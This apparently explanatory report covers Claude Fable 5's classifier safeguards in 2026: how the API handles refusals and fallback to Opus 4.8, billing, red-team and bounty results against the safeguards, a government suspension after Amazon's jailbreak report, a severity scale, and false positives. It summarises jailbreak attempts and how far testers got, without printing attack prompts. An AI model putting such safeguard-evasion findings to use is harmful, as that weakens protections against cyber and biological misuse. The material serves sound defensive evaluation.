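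Anthropic also interviewed Claude models and gave them internal documents about the safeguards. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later design, which passes requests to Opus 4.8, but still had some objections. Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve these completely but says it is working to reduce them to a level Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

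In a separate post, *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi doubted that the launched version caused no extra distress. He thought it obvious that such interventions would distress Claude, and noted that Mythos 5 had asked Anthropic to extend its welfare reviews to changes made while the model is running. Neither side offers much evidence. Anthropic published no measurements with its finding, and thezvi relied on a general view of the model and on what it had said in interviews.

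Mythos 5's stated preference for the visible fallback is also weak evidence about its welfare, since the model repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. The failures in the prototypes are easier to interpret. They show that secretly altering the model can disrupt its reasoning as well as lower the quality of its answers, whether or not it experienced anything.

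## Handling a fallback in software built on the API

Anthropic's own apps pass a flagged request to another model unless the user turns that off. In the API, a blocked request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) told developers on launch day that no account-wide setting would turn on fallback, so every request has to include its own fallback instructions.

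Suppose a student asked a homework app in June how a flu virus gets into a cell. If the developer hadn't set up a fallback, the app would have received something like this shortened response:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "category": "bio" },
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 30, "output_tokens": 0 }
}
```

The content field, which normally holds the answer, is empty here. The stop reason field records why the response ended. It would be "end_turn" if Fable 5 had finished its answer, or "max_tokens" if the answer had reached its length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "refusal" alongside these normal endings, so the response arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. An app that checks only for errors would show the student a blank answer.

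The API falls back to another model only when a classifier blocks a request. If the request is badly formed, the API returns a 400 error. If the classifiers let a question through but Fable 5 itself declines to answer, the user gets an ordinary text reply, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

### Refusal categories

At launch, Fable 5's refusals had three named categories, for hacking, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The documentation included a fourth by mid-June, after Anthropic had agreed to make its safeguard on AI development visible. Anthropic had added a fifth by November.

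| Category | Why the classifier blocked the request | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? (since 24 September 2026) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| cyber | It could help with hacking, for example by producing malware or an exploit | No |
| bio | It could help cause biological harm, for example through a dangerous laboratory method | Yes |
| frontier_llm | It could help someone build a competing AI model | Yes |
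| reasoning_extraction | It asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | It falls under another part of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

The category is null when a block doesn't match any named category, so software should check the stop reason first and use the category only as extra information. The full response also has a short explanation that the app can show to the user. Anthropic may reword this explanation at any time, so software shouldn't search it for particular phrases.

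The category of a block helps a developer decide what to do next. Another model can usually answer a blocked question about hacking or biology, but after a reasoning-extraction block, the developer needs to rewrite the prompt. The wording that triggered the block may be in a tool description that the user never sees.

### Ways to retry on another model

A developer can let the API retry the request, use code that Anthropic supplies, or write the retry from scratch.

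| | Server-side fallback | SDK middleware | Manual retry |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Where it works | Some Anthropic-run services, including the Claude API | Any platform, through an Anthropic SDK | Any platform |
| Choice of model | Anthropic's recommendation, or up to three permitted models | The developer's own ordered list | Whatever the developer programs |
| Effort | One setting on each request | Set up once in the client software | The developer writes and maintains all of it |

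Server-side fallback is the easiest option because the app makes one call and gets one response. Since 24 July, developers have been able to set it to "default", which lets Anthropic choose the substitute model for each category (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). An app with this setting gets Anthropic's new recommendations without code changes. But Anthropic doesn't publish the routing, so the developer can find out which model answered only from the response. A company that has tested its product only with Opus 4.8 would do better to name that model as the fallback.

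In June, server-side fallback worked on the Claude API and on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's service on Amazon's cloud. It didn't work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, three other cloud services that offer Claude. By November, Anthropic was recommending it for the Claude API and for a new service that Anthropic runs on Google Cloud.

Developers on other platforms can use the refusal middleware in Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the details of calling the API. Anthropic's *SDK middleware* describes middleware as code that runs just before the SDK sends a request and just after the response arrives. The refusal middleware detects a refusal and sends the same request to the next model on the developer's list. In June, it was available in five programming languages, but not in Ruby or PHP.

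A manual retry makes sense for a developer who uses neither option or needs unusual rules, such as asking the user before switching models. Batches, which are large sets of requests that Anthropic processes in the background, also need manual retries because server-side fallback doesn't work for them. The developer has to collect the refused requests and submit them again to another model.

### One request through server-side fallback

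With server-side fallback, the homework app sends the flu question with Fable 5 as the model and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 writes anything. The API then runs it on Opus 4.8 and returns that model's explanation.

The response lists Opus 4.8 as its model, although the app asked for Fable 5. The content begins with a block of type "fallback" that identifies the model that declined and the one that took over. By November, the block also included the category of the refusal. The app can use the block to show the student a notice, and has to send it back in the same place when the student asks the next question.

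The usage record contains a list called "iterations" with an entry for each attempt. In Anthropic's sample response, Fable 5's entry has 535 input tokens and no output, while Opus 4.8's has 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. The second entry has the type "fallback_message", which means that a fallback model ran. A fallback model might also refuse, because Opus 4.8 has classifiers too, so the app also has to check the stop reason. If every model refuses, the app gets the last model's refusal.

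### When the block comes partway through an answer

If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, what happens next depends on whether the app streams (displays text as the model writes it).

If the app streams the response, the words already on the screen stay there. The API inserts a marker, and Opus 4.8 continues from that point. Opus 4.8 receives Fable 5's unfinished text but not its reasoning or tool calls. Because two models wrote the answer, an app that labels answers by model should show where Opus 4.8 took over.

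If the app waits for the complete answer, the API discards Fable 5's part and Opus 4.8 starts over. The student gets a more uniform answer, but the developer still pays for the discarded text.

A block before any output is simpler to handle, but the student waits longer because the stream can't begin until the API has tried Fable 5 and started Opus 4.8.

In June, server-side fallback had an exception for tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. If Fable 5 had already used one of these tools while working on the request, Anthropic returned the refusal instead of trying another model. An app that relied on web search therefore had to handle these refusals itself, even with server-side fallback on.

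### Later turns in the same conversation

After a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, provided they also include fallback instructions. This lasts about an hour. If the student's next question is about algebra, Opus 4.8 will probably answer that too, as in Anthropic's apps.

This saves the developer a delay, and possibly a charge, on every turn, because the flu question is still in the conversation and would probably trigger the classifier again.

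Anthropic recognises the conversation by storing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its earlier part, along with the name of the model that answered. It doesn't store the messages for this purpose. The routing isn't guaranteed, so an app has to be ready for the API to try Fable 5 again at any time. In June the routing applied only to requests without streaming, but it now covers streaming requests too.

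The middleware keeps a similar record in the app's own software. A developer who retries manually has to write code that keeps the conversation on Opus 4.8, or the app may get the same refusal on every turn.

### Failures that are easy to miss

Monitoring that counts only HTTP errors will miss every refusal, so a dashboard can show a perfect success rate while users get blank answers. In batches, a refused item is also marked "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for when the two counts diverge. Answers from requests that went straight to the fallback model should be excluded from the comparison because they could hide requests that no model answered.

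Some tools turn refusals into errors so that developers can't overlook them. Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.28*, announced this behavior for his software library, which developers use to call Claude. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a similar option in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Without that option, a refused task usually scores zero, the same as a failed one.

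A fallback can also be missing from part of an app. For example, the first attempt works, but the "try again" button sends a request without the fallback instructions and gets a refusal. Agents that call other agents have the same problem, because each call needs its own fallback instructions. Bricken and colleagues note that only the agent that receives the refusal switches models, while the others stay on Fable 5.

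Refusals come and go when the fallback model is busy. Anthropic limits how much each customer can send to each model in a given time. Suppose an app can send 20 requests a minute to Opus 4.8, and a biology class produces 30 fallbacks a minute. Ten requests a minute will be refused, even though the developer set everything up correctly. The "recommended_model" field in each of those responses gives a model to try directly. The developer may need a higher limit for Opus 4.8, even if the app hardly ever uses it.

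Partial output can do more damage than a blank answer. If an app without a fallback asks Fable 5 for ten changes to a database, a classifier stops the response after six, and the app applies those six, the database may no longer work. A half-written tool call usually causes an obvious error because the software can't read it, but half an essay may look finished. When an answer streams, the stop reason comes only near the end, so an app should wait for it before acting on the text. If the reason is "refusal", Anthropic advises discarding what has arrived.

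A company that records the model it requested, instead of the one that answered, can credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Its reports might then show Fable 5 getting worse at biology when Opus 4.8 wrote those answers. Recording the model from the start of a stream doesn't always fix this, because the opening message still names Fable 5 when the response is blocked partway through. Checking for the marker doesn't always work either, because it is missing when a request goes straight to Opus 4.8. The list of attempts in the usage record shows which model answered in all these cases.

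Cost reports also need that list, because the main token counts cover only the attempt that produced the answer and leave out anything Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

### What a blocked request costs

Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) puts Opus 4.8 at half that, $5 and $25. Suppose a developer sends Fable 5 a request with 100,000 input tokens, perhaps a long technical report, and a classifier stops the answer after 2,000 output tokens:

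input: 100,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.00

output: 2,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.10

The blocked attempt costs $1.10, the same as a complete answer of that length. If Opus 4.8 then reads the same input and writes 2,000 tokens, that adds $0.50 for input and $0.05 for output, or $0.55 in total. The table assumes that neither model has cached any of the input.

| When the classifier blocks the request | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Total |
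| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Before any output, category not billed | $0.00 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Before any output, category billed | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |
| After 2,000 output tokens, any category | $1.10 | $0.55 | $1.65 |

If the answer were streamed, Opus 4.8 would also read Fable 5's 2,000 tokens, which adds a cent. An early block in an unbilled category saves the developer money, because Opus 4.8's answer costs half as much as Fable 5's would have. If the block comes late, the developer pays 50% more than an uninterrupted Fable 5 answer would cost and gets a weaker answer.

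### The cache credit

Without a refund that Anthropic calls fallback credit, long conversations would cost more after a switch to Opus 4.8. A model normally processes the whole conversation again on every turn, but developers can pay to cache the processed version. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal input price for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Each model needs its own cache, so Opus 4.8 can't use what Fable 5 has stored.

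If 90,000 of the 100,000 tokens were already in Fable 5's cache, storing them again for Opus 4.8 would cost 90,000 × $6.25 / 1,000,000, or about 56 cents. With the credit, the developer pays only to read them, which costs 90,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000, or about 5 cents. The credit doesn't refund Fable 5's charges.

Server-side fallback and the middleware apply the credit automatically. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how to claim it in a manual retry. The refusal includes a one-off code, called a token, which the developer sends with the retry within five minutes. The retry has to contain exactly the same messages, tools and other instructions as the blocked request. If the developer changes the conversation first, for instance by removing Fable 5's reasoning, the retry no longer matches.

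If the API rejects the code, the software can still retry the request without it. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* gives Bedrock customers the same advice and treats the credit purely as a way to save money.

### Why Anthropic began charging for some refusals

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for refusals that came before any output. The rule applied to Fable 5 from the start and covered every category. These refusals didn't count against rate limits either. This helped developers whose harmless requests set off the new classifiers, but it also let an attacker test one wording after another for free until one got through.

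On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals about biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction. According to the documentation, the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic chose these categories because it had measured few false positives in them. Early refusals about hacking remain free.

The charge does little to deter attackers who use short prompts. A thousand attempts with a 500-token prompt would cost $5 at Fable 5's price, while the same number with a 100,000-token prompt would cost $1,000. Rate limits may deter attackers more, because they slow down even those who don't mind paying. By November, refused requests counted against those limits in every category.

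Some harmless users also pay for refusals. A low volume of false positives doesn't imply a low rate, and the count may exclude requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A virologist with a legitimate research question can now pay Fable 5's input price for a refusal, then pay again for an answer from an Opus model. Someone whose prompt triggers the reasoning-extraction block pays for the refusal and then for another attempt with a new prompt.

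## Testing whether the safeguards stop misuse

Anthropic charges for some refusals because it expects people to keep trying to get past the classifiers. A classifier that catches a plainly worded harmful request can still miss the same request when someone disguises it. Before launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards against both plain and disguised requests. The safeguards caught nearly all of the undisguised tasks, but experts made some progress in bypassing them within days.

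### Harmful tasks with no disguise

The clearest figures come from ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reported that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The total matches the number of runs it gave Mythos 5, which tried each of 41 flaws five times in each of two versions of the test. Anthropic doesn't describe how far the model got in the three runs the safeguards missed.

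In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress on these tasks". The claim referred to a graph of other tests, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 27 turns of work. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026), a post for the security company Endor Labs, lists those tests as Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. At least two of them give no credit for groundwork. OSS-Fuzz awards nothing until the model causes a crash, and the Firefox test awards nothing until the model controls a register, so Fable 5 could spend 20 turns reading code in either test and still score zero.

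ExploitBench gives credit for early steps, so some runs may well have passed a milestone or two before the safeguards flagged them. Anthropic didn't report what the scores were when that happened. It also ran the benchmark with the safeguards off, so the 27 turns probably show when the classifiers would have stepped in, not when they stopped the model.

The safeguards could also have flagged some runs much later than the average. If they flagged half the runs at turn 4 and half at turn 50, the average would still be 27, and an attacker would get much more useful output from the later half. The ExploitBench result doesn't support the description "no progress", although it is a fair description of the scores in the launch graph.

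Catching attacks would be weak evidence that the classifiers work if they flagged everything related to security. In June, Compagna tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real code and saw no blocks.

### How testers tried to get past the safeguards

For the evasion tests, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. The tasks took anywhere from a few actions to many. Models as capable as Opus 4.6 or 4.7 could usually complete them, so if a tester failed, the likely cause was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

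Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" but not to provide perfect protection, and it promised to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. A fair reading of the results therefore has to consider how skilled each tester was and how long they tried.

Many of the testers didn't attack Fable 5 itself. They attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards.

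| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
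| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, and sometimes several steps of an attack |

### The two bounties

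Anthropic ran both bounties with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests to break AI systems. Participants worked in a version of Claude Code. They could write the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) and use other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work.

By 5 June, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per attempt. Many participants were probably making quick variations, so the number of attempts overstates how thorough the test was. The two successes were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each needed an approach tailored to that task.

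The rules also limited participants. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker using the API could do both. The launch announcement cited the 1,000 hours as evidence for Fable 5's classifiers without mentioning that participants had attacked a different model. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained the probe on Opus 4.8.

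The private contest used Fable 5 itself and produced no jailbreaks. It was also much smaller, partly because Anthropic checked who the participants were and because it was short. Participants found it so difficult that Anthropic began paying them by the hour to keep them interested.

### The automated attacker

Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to decline harmful requests. The attacker could rewind or restart a conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the short tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

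This is Anthropic's best evidence of improvement, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on each model. Small differences in how the models behave can't explain the drop from 57% to 5%. But the tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. The result also depends on the attacker's skill, and a person who learns from each failure over several days may do much better than an AI model that gets 400 turns.

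Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% wasn't a serious weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. This argument is reasonable for a task like encrypting files on a server, which administrators do every day. It would be less reassuring if an attacker could link several such tasks into a larger operation.

### What experts achieved in a few days

Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, got further than the bounty participants. It found one strategy that let it exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. The strategy had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, and the company took five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five more days trying to apply a published jailbreak method. It got answers to some single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but it found no universal jailbreak.

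In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen successful jailbreaks of its production system on complex, realistic tasks. Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8, so the Firefox result doesn't contradict this, but it does show that the safeguards can fail on a task Anthropic especially wants to block. The same failure could be more serious with Fable 5, whose underlying model is far better at writing exploits.

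The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, though they were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model.

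The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 answered no single harmful requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The institute got it to answer such requests within hours, using a method it developed itself. Both results can be right because Anthropic trained the classifiers on attacks that resemble known ones. An attacker who copies a prompt from a forum will probably fail, but that is little evidence that someone able to invent a new one would fail too.

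The institute warned that its results were preliminary and that nobody should rank Fable 5 against other models by how long the testing took. Its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks, which slowed them down.

Whether the institute had found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. At launch, Anthropic wrote that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", but acknowledged that the institute had made progress towards one. Under a looser definition, a method that gets answers to many single questions could count as universal. Anthropic worries most about long tasks, but a skilled attacker could use answers to single questions and do the rest of the work without the model.

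On 30 June, three weeks after the release, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that expert researchers were still looking for one.

### A disputed claim after launch

Within days of the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

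The first part of the reply is plausible because fallback means that Opus 4.8 may have written an answer that appears in a Fable 5 conversation. A screenshot of a harmful answer therefore doesn't prove that Fable 5's safeguards failed. The review of past usage is weaker evidence, since a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers might also go undetected by the systems that search for misuse afterwards.

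### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, set off a much larger dispute. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share the report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

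A source at Anthropic described Friday differently, saying the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained national security threat.

The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

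The Center for AI Safety wrote in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that the US administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

### The argument over how serious the finding was

The administration thought Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official said the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they were below the level Mythos had set. The administration would want to review any model at or above that level before release.

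The government has a reason to worry about even a minor jailbreak. If researchers can bypass part of the safeguards within days, others may bypass more of them, and the model behind them is unusually good at cyberattacks. But the letter contained no technical details, and officials made their case to reporters anonymously.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that evening, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

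The warning is right if any narrow jailbreak is enough reason to recall a model, since every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. But the official quoted by Axios described a rule for models at the Mythos level, which would not have affected most of the industry.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report's contents justified. In her view, the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask, and the model had answered as it should. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report and didn't work for either side, although it was Anthropic that shared the report with her.

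### Whether weaker models could do the same

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported that all eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report weren't dangerous in themselves, because an attacker could have gotten them from a cheaper model. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and didn't say how many attempts or how much help each model got.

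The comparison also doesn't show what the same method could have done with harder targets. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it didn't describe any tests on such targets. The method may work only on routine requests, which weaker models can also handle. But if it could also have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model can find, the examples in the report would understate the danger.

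Anthropic called the finding a borderline case within its safety margin. That description fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. Anthropic's rules class exploit development as high-risk dual use, so the safeguards failed in this one case, even though the result was harmless.

### The new classifier and Fable 5's return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

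The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it, which an attacker would probably try next. The classifier also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore improves security mainly if the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Opus 4.8 would fail.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government imposed the export controls. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

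That judgement is hard to check because it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting it. The Center for AI Safety wrote that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell which attacks CAISI tried or how long it spent on them.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks to it quickly. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

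### An outside test in July

The research organisation FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, after the model's return. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a tool that broke known jailbreaks into parts and automatically recombined them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four companies' models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

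It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one with its tool, if one existed, would cost an attacker more than $14,000. An attacker could spend $58 to find one for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, and less than $300 to find one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Expert guidance exposed many more universal jailbreaks in the weaker models. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counted 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro from random search. When experts steered the search, the counts rose to 385 and 231.

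This test is especially useful because it covered chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking. Anthropic published detailed robustness tests for its new cybersecurity classifiers, but the system card has no comparable section on the new biology classifiers. FAR.AI also tested every model the same way, whereas Anthropic's tests cover only its own models.

FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard and warns that passing it doesn't make a model secure. It tested a representative set of easily available attacks. A criminal gang or a state weapons programme could easily afford $14,000. The result shows that Fable 5 resists cheap attacks built from known methods, but a well-funded team with new methods might still succeed.

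### A scale for jailbreak severity

The June dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, developed with its Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

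- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth measures how many different targets and types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the score understates the danger, for instance because the developer can't fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

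The ratings below apply the scale to Amazon's finding. They are the author's estimate, not an official score.

| Axis | Evidence | Author's estimate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Capability gain | Weaker models reproduced the same outputs | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique found several vulnerabilities but led to only one exploit demonstration | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | Anthropic called the technique relatively simple, and Moussouris compared the prompts to defenders' ordinary questions | High |
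| Discoverability | Amazon reported it within days of the launch, but the report was confidential | Unclear |
| Overall level | Scoring stops when capability gain is zero | CJS-0 |

The discoverability of Amazon's finding is hard to score because the finding might fit either of two descriptions in the draft. A technique that is very easy to find gets the full score even if nobody has published it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

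The estimate depends almost entirely on the capability gain. If tests on harder targets had shown even a small gain, the other three axes would have counted too, and the technique's ease of use would have raised the total. Two people who disagreed only about the gain could therefore reach quite different levels.

The scale probably wouldn't have settled the argument in June. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which is all a CJS-0 rating covers, but officials were also worried about what the model behind the safeguards could do. The scale would at least have made the disagreement clearer, because the government would have had to say which score it disputed or why it thought the level should be higher.

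It also matters who assigns the score. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. A common scale would give researchers firmer grounds to challenge a company's rating. But a company with the final say could still keep a rating low by deciding that the capability gain was zero.

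By November, the effort had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Forum had proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easily an attacker can use them.

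## Counting harmless requests caught by mistake

A safeguard that resists attackers can still block too many people who mean no harm. The main public figure on this is from the launch announcement, where Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The figure counts sessions, so one fallback in a long session weighs the same as thirty. It also mixes correct and mistaken fallbacks.

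An average over all users can also hide a group whose sessions fall back far more often. Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions fall back, compared with 1% of everyone else's. With these invented numbers, the overall rate is 0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 3.7%. Anthropic could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back, even though biologists would complete only one in ten of theirs entirely on the model they had chosen.

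Anthropic also published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it must come from people with early access or from trial runs on other traffic rather than from public use of Fable 5. Several of the companies whose results Anthropic cited at launch had tested the model on programming or finance, which seldom involve viruses or symptoms. If most early users were like them, the figure would understate how often the general public's requests triggered a fallback.

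### Misreported figures of 0.05% and 95%

A much smaller number, 0.05% of queries, also circulated in June, attributed to Fast Company. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* repeated it as Anthropic's own figure, but it doesn't appear in the launch announcement. Most likely, someone wrote 5% as the decimal 0.05 and then added a percent sign, which made the number a hundred times too small.

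Two Anthropic figures are close to 0.05%, but neither measures Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on AI development to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and an earlier classifier for questions about weapons would have refused 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nothing from Anthropic supports the figure of 0.05% of queries, so it isn't worth using, though it and the figure of 5% of sessions could both be right if a typical session had about 100 queries.

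Silicon Canals, a technology news site, erred in the other direction by quoting the announcement as putting the trigger rate at "more than 95% of sessions". That is roughly the share of sessions with no fallback.

### The complaints in June

Users began posting examples of harmless requests caught by mistake within a day of the launch. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider reporter described asking Fable 5 how cancer misinformation spreads online and what types of cancer there are. The app switched to Opus 4.8 and showed a notice before the answer. According to Silicon Canals, The Verge also found that the biology classifier reacted to questions with no plausible connection to biosecurity.

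*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), published by the technology news site The Register, collected more cases. One user asked for help editing the résumé of an application security architect. Another wanted to use Fable 5 on management software for laboratories that do no research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

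Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the first message of essentially every Claude Code session on his account went to Opus 4.8. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!".

One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine learning preprint. The request may have triggered the safeguard on AI development. The user said Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

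These complaints involve two different problems. Anthropic had announced that it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so the classifier probably worked as intended when it flagged the question about types of cancer. The user still lost an answer from Fable 5, but retraining the classifier to follow the same policy more accurately wouldn't have helped. Anthropic didn't mean to block requests like the résumé or the greeting. The question about online misinformation falls between these cases because it concerns a disease but requires no biology.

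### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic had predicted much of this. The notice in the Business Insider test said that the safeguards might flag "safe, normal content", and that they let Anthropic offer Mythos-level ability in other areas sooner.

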